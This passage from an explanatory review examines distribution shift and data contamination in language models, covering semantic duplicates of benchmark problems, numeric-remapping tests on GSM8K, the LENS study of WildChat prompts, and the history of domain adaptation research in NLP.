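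Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces. The filters that developers use against leakage removed few of them. All the filters together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The later-stage data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. (The team has since corrected the error.)

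It is debatable whether all of this counts as leakage, because learning from such examples is partly just learning to program. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and many programmers have published code that does this. A training example also counts as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem than the test task.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also tested how the duplicates affect accuracy. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by just as much on the other half, but stayed at about 28% on TrueDetective, a related test. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model improves on the whole benchmark without improving on similar ones. The evidence that it doesn't improve on similar benchmarks is weak, since guessing scores about 24% on TrueDetective,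 and an improvement may not show up on a test that is far too hard for the model. Duplicates of problems from MBPP, a programming test, did raise accuracy on a similar test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

In a more realistic experiment, the training set had 10,000 examples, including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems, which is about the rate per problem estimated for MBPP. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 problems after this training than after training without duplicates. But the duplicates together made up 5% of the training set, and problems like those of any one benchmark probably make up a much smaller share of a general corpus.

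### Tests with a known relation to the training data

The surest way to know what a model was trained on is to train a small one from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a corpus of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. Adding one error per word to a chosen share of the words then moves the text out of distribution by a known amount. The model processes single characters, so misspelled words don't also break into unfamiliar tokens. This setup is good for testing detection methods, but a model trained only on simple stories can't show how a chatbot would perform on legal documents.

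Larger models with public training data allow a more natural test. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, took Wikipedia passages from six question-answering datasets and found versions edited by Wikipedia users that still contained the answers. They measured how similar each version was to the article in the model's training data, then tested eight models with up to 13 billion parameters.

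The models' accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one seven-billion-parameter model scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on the least similar. Accuracy fell less on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages. People's accuracy did not consistently decline on the four datasets where Wu and colleagues checked it, so the edits had not simply ruined the passages.

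The 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, probably because Wu and colleagues removed every question that the model could answer without the passage. The remaining yes-or-no questions are ones the model got wrong unaided, so a model that ignored the passage would get almost all of them wrong again. The result therefore suggests that models relied more on their unaided answers when a passage was unfamiliar. It doesn't show that they would get seven out of eight ordinary questions wrong.

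Researchers can test closed models on text written after training ended, as Lazaridou and colleagues did with their outdated models. The training data can't contain copies of such text, but it may contain semantic duplicates, since a programming problem published yesterday may need the same algorithm as one from 2015. The text also stops being new once developers train the next model on it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks continually and reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance.

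### New numbers in old problems

Researchers can also alter problems that a model has probably seen, as Huang and colleagues did by hand for MATH-Perturb. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) automates this for school arithmetic. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. A language model writes the calculation as a formula, a + a/d, and a program checks that a = 48 and d = 2 give the known answer. The language model then proposes a = 30 and d = 5, the formula gives 36, and the program replaces only the affected phrases, so "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". The numbers stay small and the solution method doesn't change.

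Barker and colleagues used problems that GPT-OSS, the best of their three models, had originally answered correctly. After strict checks, they kept altered versions of 732 of the 1,885 such problems from GSM8K, a widely used test. They report each model's drop from 100%, but only GPT-OSS had solved all the originals. They don't report the other two models' accuracy on the originals, though those models' overall scores limit what it could have been. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 of the full 2,000 problems and GPT-OSS missed 115, so DeepSeek-R1 must have solved between 1,544 and 1,659 of the 1,885.

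| Model | All 2,000 originals | The 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved | Altered versions | Reported drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 100% | 87.8% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 81.9–88.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 80.2–86.3% | 74.2% | 25.8 |

If the 732 problems are typical of the 1,885, DeepSeek-R1 lost between 1 and 7 points because of the new numbers, and Gemma4 lost between 6 and 12. The drop for GPT-OSS is probably too large as well. Its 100% score comes from leaving out every problem it got wrong, and it might have missed some of the remaining problems on a second attempt. But GPT-OSS also did the rewriting, so problems whose structure it misunderstood were more likely to drop out. Some apparent errors may be answers the models never finished or the scoring program could not read.

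All three models solved between 96.6% and 100% of the altered problems from MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets with shorter and more regular problems. A model that had only memorised answers would have failed on these too. The losses on GSM8K are therefore more likely to involve its longer and more varied wording, although Barker and colleagues did not test this separately.

### Prompts from real users

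Arithmetic problems are a small part of what people send to chatbots. The 2026 study by Seegmiller and Preum, which they call LENS, uses real prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations. The users had free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing what they wrote. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and reply from 479,000 conversations classified as English, and divided them in three ways:

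- by time, into 12 periods of equal size, which they call months
- by user group, into eight groups, according to how early people began using the service and how many prompts they sent per day
- by place, into nine states, cities and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo

They fine-tuned three pretrained models (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion) on prompts and replies from one period, group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. There were 27 training sets, which makes 81 models, and 192 combinations of training and test data. (The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts counts the same data again for every combination. The 81 models had about 675,000 between them.)

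A request for a funny story has no correct answer, so Seegmiller and Preum could not measure accuracy. Instead, they trained a comparison model on data from the test period, group or place, leaving out the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts in each combination, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

The table gives averages over the three base models. A lower MAUVE or BLEU score means more shift. The last three columns show how often the model trained on other data lost to the comparison model, beat it or tied with it. Between 2% and 3% of comparisons have no reported result.

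| What changes | Combinations | MAUVE | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | 0.57 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

All three kinds of shift are clearly larger than the differences between random samples. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of the most contrasting prompts and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to give more instructions about format, while heavy users often reused the same template. Because they chose the prompts for contrast, the sample exaggerates the typical difference.

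The paper's abstract describes the results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose a comparison with a good answer if the other answer is slightly better. The average also combines models trained on earlier prompts, which lost only somewhat more often than they won, with models trained on another group or place, which hardly ever won.

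MAUVE doesn't predict this difference, since user groups are closer together than time periods by that measure. It predicts losses better within a single kind of shift. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar by MAUVE (0.54), and the model trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on the California ones, compared with an average of 88% for places.

### What the loss rates compare

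Much of the contrast between time and user groups may come from how Seegmiller and Preum built the comparison models. When they tested on month 5, they trained the comparison model on months 0 to 5. If the other model had trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the comparison model's data came from those same months, and only about a sixth came from month 5. For user groups and places, they trained the comparison model only on data from the test group or place, and the other model on none of that data. The comparison model had much less of an advantage in the time tests, so it should outperform the other model less often there, even if shift over time does just as much harm.

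WildChat's replies come from several OpenAI models, which can also confound comparisons over time. If later months contain more replies from better models, the comparison model was trained on better answers and would have an advantage even if the prompts had not changed.

Differences in the quality of the training sets can't explain the results for groups and places. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair in both directions, and models had an advantage on data from the group or place they were trained on. A model trained on Californian data did worse in Tokyo than one trained on Tokyo data, and the Tokyo model did worse in California than the Californian one.

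The cause of that advantage is less certain. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but they don't report keeping each person's prompts on one side of the split between training and test. One heavy user's template appeared several times in the sample they read. A prompt from Massachusetts asks for a detailed story about one character from the TV series *Z Nation*, and its author may well have asked for others. If so, the comparison model trained on near-copies of its test prompts, and part of its advantage comes from the soft contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues describe. The loss rate would then measure the benefit of training on the same people's earlier prompts, rather than the benefit of learning how people in Massachusetts write. Putting all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set would separate the two.

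The appendices reveal some smaller weaknesses. The models for places were trained on 5,000 prompts, and the others on 10,000. At least one prompt in the supposedly English data from Paris is in French, so some of the shift between places is a change of language. GPT-4o is told to ignore the order of the two answers, but the paper doesn't mention repeating comparisons with the order reversed. Seegmiller and Preum give the distance between random samples but no loss rate for models trained on two of them, which would show how GPT-4o judges two models that ought to be equally good.

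### From small models to frontier models

All three base models had only been pretrained, so they learned to follow instructions mainly from 5,000 to 10,000 examples from a single period, group or place. They were fine-tuned with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters, and saw each example once. Developers of frontier models use far larger and more varied sets of instructions. A fairer test for such models would train on many groups together and hold one out for testing, but Seegmiller and Preum say they did not investigate mixing distributions.

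Increasing the model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters changed the loss rates by less than two points. This is weak evidence about larger models, because each model competed with a comparison model of its own size. If both became much better, the loss rate could stay the same.

The findings apply most directly to the small, specialised models that Seegmiller and Preum had in mind, such as those for customer service or medical dialogue. A company that fine-tunes one on its first customers' questions has good reason to test it again when different customers arrive. The study doesn't show that frontier models give worse answers to people in Tokyo than to people in California.

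### Is broad pretraining enough?

A natural shift may do little harm if the pretraining data already contain every kind of text that people send. The shift then changes only the proportions of each kind, as with the short and long reviews, and accuracy falls only if harder texts become more common. Spiesberger and colleagues call a version of this argument a fundamental objection to their own project. The objection is that developers can try to bring all common tasks into the training distribution, and that models may be useful even if their generalisation is largely shallow. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* also credits extensive training data with making large models more robust, but warns that performance can fall abruptly when the language changes or the text is full of jargon.

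The best recent evidence for this view comes from studies that emphasise the losses. In LENS, models trained on older prompts were at only a small disadvantage, although this natural shift, as measured by MAUVE, was far outside the range of random samples. Barker and colleagues found that new numbers made almost no difference on two of the three datasets, and perhaps very little for DeepSeek-R1 on the third, though these shifts are synthetic.

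Wu and colleagues provide the main evidence against it. Their models had trained on Wikipedia, often including an earlier version of the same article, but still lost accuracy when people had rewritten the passage. Broad coverage of a source therefore didn't protect them from ordinary edits. Those models were small, however, and nobody has repeated the test on a frontier model, because it requires access to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues add that filling in the gaps between known examples, even if done well, may be less useful in practice than generalising to new ones.

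Broad pretraining also can't determine the correct label when the same text has different labels in different settings. A user can sometimes state the missing context in the prompt. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* notes that this can turn the concept shift into a covariate shift. Pretraining may already cover the resulting shift. But the user has to know what has changed and be able to put it into words, which is hard when the difference is an annotator's unstated idea of what counts as offensive.

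## Is text shift understudied? The argument premise by premise

Researchers who study text and those who study tables have both complained that their area is neglected. Gardner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that tables had no benchmark suite for shift and that analyses of how shift lowers accuracy had mostly covered vision and language, so they saw text as already well studied. Cai and Ye, who also work on tables, wrote in 2025 that the study of shift began in computer vision and that its methods were mainly designed for images. Seegmiller and Preum, who work on language, wrote in 2026 that hardly anyone had measured shift in the prompts people send to chatbots.

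These complaints are compatible because each is about a different gap. Gardner and colleagues wanted a shared set of tests, Cai and Ye wanted methods suited to tables that change over time, and Seegmiller and Preum wanted measurements. A field can have very few papers that establish how the data changed, even if it has hundreds about models that fail on new data.

The argument that text is understudied has four premises: general research on shift relies on images and tables, language researchers neglected the problem, these researchers assume shifts instead of measuring them, and known causes explain the neglect.

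### Counting the benchmark datasets

Three well-known benchmark suites cover several kinds of data: WILDS (ten datasets in its 2021 version), Wild-Time, and Shifts, which Andrey Malinin and colleagues released in 2021 and later extended.

| Suite | Images | Text | Tables | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 (program code, molecules) |
| Wild-Time | 2 | 2 | 1 (hospital records) | 0 |
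| Shifts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 (vehicle movements) |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Images make up 45% of the datasets, text 25% and tables 15%. Gardner and colleagues cited WILDS and DomainBed as successful benchmarks. Together these benchmarks have 17 datasets, of which 13 are images, two are text and none are tables. The complaint about tables was therefore justified, but text was much closer to tables than to images in number of datasets.

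Benchmark suites for a single kind of data also appeared first for images. ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 date from 2019 and DomainBed from 2020. The text suites GLUE-X and BOSS followed in 2022 and 2023, and the tabular suites TableShift and WhyShift in 2023.

Counting datasets is a crude method. A dataset that hundreds of papers use counts the same as one that nobody uses, and the totals depend on the choice of suites. Adding BOSS to the table, for example, would give text 25 of 40 datasets.

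Some methods also moved from images to text. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers first looked for tiny changes to a picture that would make a model misclassify it, and later found single patterns that worked on any picture of a given class. Language researchers then found nonsense phrases that similarly cause errors when added to any text of a class. Anyone would notice such a phrase, whereas a change to pixels can be too small to see, so the researchers have to assume that adding the phrase doesn't change the text's meaning or label.

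General research on shift does rely heavily on images, then, but not on tables, which had even fewer datasets than text.

### Twenty years of domain adaptation

Cai and Ye are wrong about where the study of distribution shift began. They trace it to computer vision, but the earliest work they cite for this is from 2011, and language researchers were publishing on the problem by 2006. These researchers called it domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model from one domain to work in another.

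In 2006 John Blitzer and colleagues wanted to identify parts of speech in biomedical abstracts, but their labelled examples came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their method started from words that are common and behave alike in both collections, such as "from" and "required", and used unlabelled text to learn which other words tend to occur near them. The newspaper seldom uses "signal" as a biologist would, but "signal" comes before "required" in the abstracts much as "investment" does in the newspaper, so the program could classify it as a noun.

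That same year Ben-David and colleagues, including Blitzer, tested their theory of domain adaptation on this task. The proxy A-distance, which researchers now use for all kinds of data, was therefore tested on text from the start. In 2007 Blitzer and colleagues studied Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and found that the distance between two product categories was a good predictor of how well a classifier would transfer between them.

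Hal Daumé proposed a simpler method in 2007 for developers who have some labels from the new domain. It gives the classifier three copies of every feature, one general, one for the old domain and one for the new. If x is the original list of features, the two kinds of text become

old domain: (x, x, 0) and new domain: (x, 0, x).

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, the review of 449 papers, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. With Daumé's method, a classifier could give the phrase a weight of −2 in the software copy, +2 in the mascara copy and 0 in the general copy, which applies to both products. "Excellent" could get +2 in the general copy. Language researchers have therefore had a way to handle a changing relation between words and labels for almost twenty years.

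Researchers in computer vision later built on this work. Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described in full in 2016, trains a model to produce representations from which a second classifier can't tell the domains apart. The goal is, in effect, to reduce the proxy A-distance to zero. Ganin and colleagues based the method on Ben-David's theory and tested it on Amazon reviews as well as images. Gardner and colleagues included it among the 19 methods they tried on tables.

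Domain adaptation became especially active in machine translation, where it has its own standard datasets and its own tracks in the field's annual competition. Interest in generalisation more broadly was also high. In the five years before the review, more than 1,200 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for language processing, mentioned generalisation in their title or abstract. (Some of these only generalise a method, which has nothing to do with shift.)

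But this work had little effect on how researchers routinely evaluated models. For decades they mostly split one collection at random into training and test sets, so their best-known scores were in-distribution. When pretrained models arrived, researchers fine-tuned them for each task and still usually tested them on random splits. Scores on the GLUE benchmark rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. This showed how quickly models were improving, but not how well they would do on text from other sources. Image researchers did the same, and the main ImageNet score was in-distribution too.

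### Three literatures with different measures

Li and colleagues found that language researchers had studied shift in three separate lines of research, and that nobody had discussed all three together in depth. Linyi Yang and colleagues, who published another survey in 2023, also thought the field lacked a comprehensive review.

- **Domain generalisation** tests a model on text from a new source, such as fiction after training on news.
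- **Dataset bias** concerns accidental patterns that predict the label in one dataset but not in general. In one collection of *New York Times* articles, 88.6% of the reference summaries draw on the first half of the article. A model that learns to copy the opening will do well there and badly on texts that save their main point for the end.
- **Adversarial robustness** concerns small changes, such as typing errors or synonyms, that a program chooses because they make a particular model fail.

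Li and colleagues treat all three as covariate shift. This makes the three lines easier to compare, but they have to assume that the correct label depends on the text in the same way everywhere. They advise caution about cases where this assumption fails.

The three lines also measure failure differently. Researchers on domains and dataset bias usually report accuracy on a fixed test set. Researchers on adversarial robustness often report the attack success rate, which is usually the share of a model's correct predictions that the attack overturns. If a classifier is right on 90% of the original texts and the attack succeeds 60% of the time, its accuracy on the attacked texts is

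0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 36%.

The program chose its changes to defeat this one classifier and would produce different texts against another. Comparing the apparent shift gap of −54 points with another classifier's gap would therefore not compare the two models under the same shift.

Improvements in one line of research also don't reliably carry over to another. Li and colleagues cite some methods designed for one kind of shift that also helped with others, and some that made performance on other kinds worse. For instance, some researchers tried to make models more robust by removing training examples that a simple classifier could solve. This substantially lowered accuracy in distribution, and sometimes out of distribution.

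Even the names of the shifts differ between papers. Li and colleagues use "label distribution shift" for a change in p(y), while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which is called concept shift here. A search for "label shift" will therefore find papers on two different problems, and the correction for one doesn't work for the other.

So language researchers did study shift for years, under several names, but their results are often hard to combine, and they seldom made shift part of their standard tests.

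### Measured and assumed shifts

The complaint that text researchers assume shifts without measuring them is better founded. The main evidence comes from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Its 20 authors searched the ACL Anthology for papers with "generalise" or "generalisation", in either spelling, in the title or abstract. They removed papers that didn't test generalisation or that combined text with other kinds of data, which left 449 papers with 619 experiments. One reviewer classified each paper, a second checked the result, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

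| Type of shift in the review | What changes | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) | The vast majority of experiments |
| "Label" (concept shift) | p(y\|x) | Typically occurs between pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Full | Both p(x) and p(y\|x) | Typically occurs between pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Multiple | More than one pair of datasets differs | Several studies |
| Assumed | Nobody has checked | Unexpectedly common, and a growing share |

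An assumed shift is one that researchers rely on without checking how the test data relate to the training data. Some consider the shift plausible on linguistic grounds. Others can't check because the training data are secret, as in the BIG-bench example. The reviewers also mention the papers that introduced GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which presented no extensive analysis of how the tests related to the training data, even though their authors had access to it.

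The reviewers found that the share of assumed shifts rose over the five years they tracked, and they call this a move in the wrong direction. They think the main cause is the use of ever larger general-purpose corpora, many of them not public. Their data fit this explanation, since most assumed shifts are in experiments that test a pretrained model without fine-tuning it. On GenBench, the project's website, they write that they include the category "hopefully temporarily". But the papers they reviewed date from 2022 or earlier, so the review doesn't show how common assumed shifts are in tests of current chatbots.

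The review may also understate the problem, because an experiment could count as covariate shift without anyone having measured p(y|x). The reviewers accepted a classification if it was well grounded in earlier research, such as the common assumption that a change of domain is a covariate shift. They acknowledge that a change of domain often alters p(y|x) too, but they still classified it as covariate shift if the task stayed the same and the paper didn't specify otherwise. A study that trained on software reviews and tested on mascara reviews would therefore normally count as covariate shift, even though "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara.

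This was a reasonable way to classify hundreds of papers, since the reviewers think it is usually impossible to estimate the true difference between two natural distributions. But "the vast majority" therefore describes the shifts researchers intended to study, and doesn't show that concept shift is rare in text. The classification also ignores the size of a shift, so moving between two newspapers could fall into the same category as moving from newspapers to tweets.

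Even the experiments classified as concept shift mostly study the move from pretraining to fine-tuning, where p(y|x) typically changes because the model gets a new task, such as identifying parts of speech after learning to predict the next word. That is very different from two groups of annotators applying different rules to the same posts.

The review's search terms would also miss a paper that used only words such as "domain adaptation" or "robustness". The review covers only text, so it can't show whether researchers working on images or tables assume shifts less often. ImageNetV2 and TableShift also left much about their shifts unexplained.

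Liu and colleagues did go further with tables, dividing the loss of accuracy between covariate shift and concept shift. The larger studies of text, such as those by Calderon and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, don't include this breakdown, and few researchers have isolated a change in p(y|x) as Kern and colleagues did.

Many papers therefore study shift in text, but researchers have both measured and explained few of these shifts. Some work on tables is ahead in this respect.

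### Possible causes

**Difficulty.** Shift in text is certainly hard to measure. We can only infer that this has put researchers off, and it can't be the whole explanation. The method that Liu and colleagues used on tables needs labelled examples from both settings and a way to estimate which setting an example came from. Amazon reviews of different products meet both conditions, so an analyst could apply the method to embeddings of the reviews. It would wrongly count the loss of some content in the embeddings as concept shift, but the same error occurs in tables when a column is missing.

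**There is no agreed right answer.** If a text has one label in training and another in the test, it isn't clear which answer would show that a model generalises well. The reviewers suggest that researchers therefore treat concept shift as an obstacle to remove, either by training the model further or by adding the domain to the input. Existing techniques also handle covariate shift more easily than other kinds. This is informed but untested opinion, though it would explain why researchers so rarely test for concept shift when the task stays the same.

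**Separate communities.** There is good evidence that the three lines of research are separate and use different measures and terms. This makes their results harder to combine, but the claim that it reduced the amount of research is conjecture. Three communities may well publish more papers than one, even if some of the papers duplicate each other.

**Too little suitable data.** This is a weak explanation for neglect, although some text does lack dates and information about its authors. Amazon reviews come with dates and reviewer identities, news articles have dates, and Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat to compare both periods and groups of users. Text is also easier to collect than tables of personal records. The reviewers of this literature found that researchers had tested models across time on only a limited range of tasks, but that may have been due more to the researchers' interests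 than to the data they had. The real shortage is probably of labels, because finding out whether p(y|x) has changed requires someone to label the same texts again under other rules or at another time.

**Scale.** Some researchers may believe that large models have made the problem obsolete. The reviewers mention the argument that nearly every practical use of a model trained on an enormous amount of English is close to in-distribution. They decline to judge it, but ask researchers who think their setting requires no generalisation to say so and explain why. There is no evidence that this belief has reduced research on shift. Over the five years the reviewers tracked, the share of studies that directly tested pretrained models increased, as did the share that examined shifts at several stages of training.

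The size and secrecy of training corpora are better supported as a cause, though they would explain why researchers assume shifts without checking for them, not a lack of papers. Researchers can't compare a test with a corpus they can't see. Even with a public corpus, the comparison takes a lot of work, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' search for semantic duplicates.
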